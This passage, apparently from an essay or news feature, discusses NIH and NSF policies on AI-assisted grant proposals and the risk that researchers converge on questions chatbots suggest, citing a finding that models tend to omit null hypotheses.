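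Funding agencies have so far relied on rules about authorship. Since July 2025 NIH has not treated applications "substantially developed by AI" as an applicant's original work, and NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI. Neither policy directly addresses whether researchers are converging on the same questions. A researcher could write every word of a proposal on a topic suggested by a chatbot, and the text would not show where the topic came from.

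A scientist who knows what a model tends to leave out can ask for it, for instance by requesting three hypotheses that predict no effect. But somebody has to notice the omission first. Bao and colleagues could notice that null hypotheses were missing because they could compare the models' suggestions with the authors' own hypotheses. That comparison will become harder to make as more authors start from the models' suggestions.
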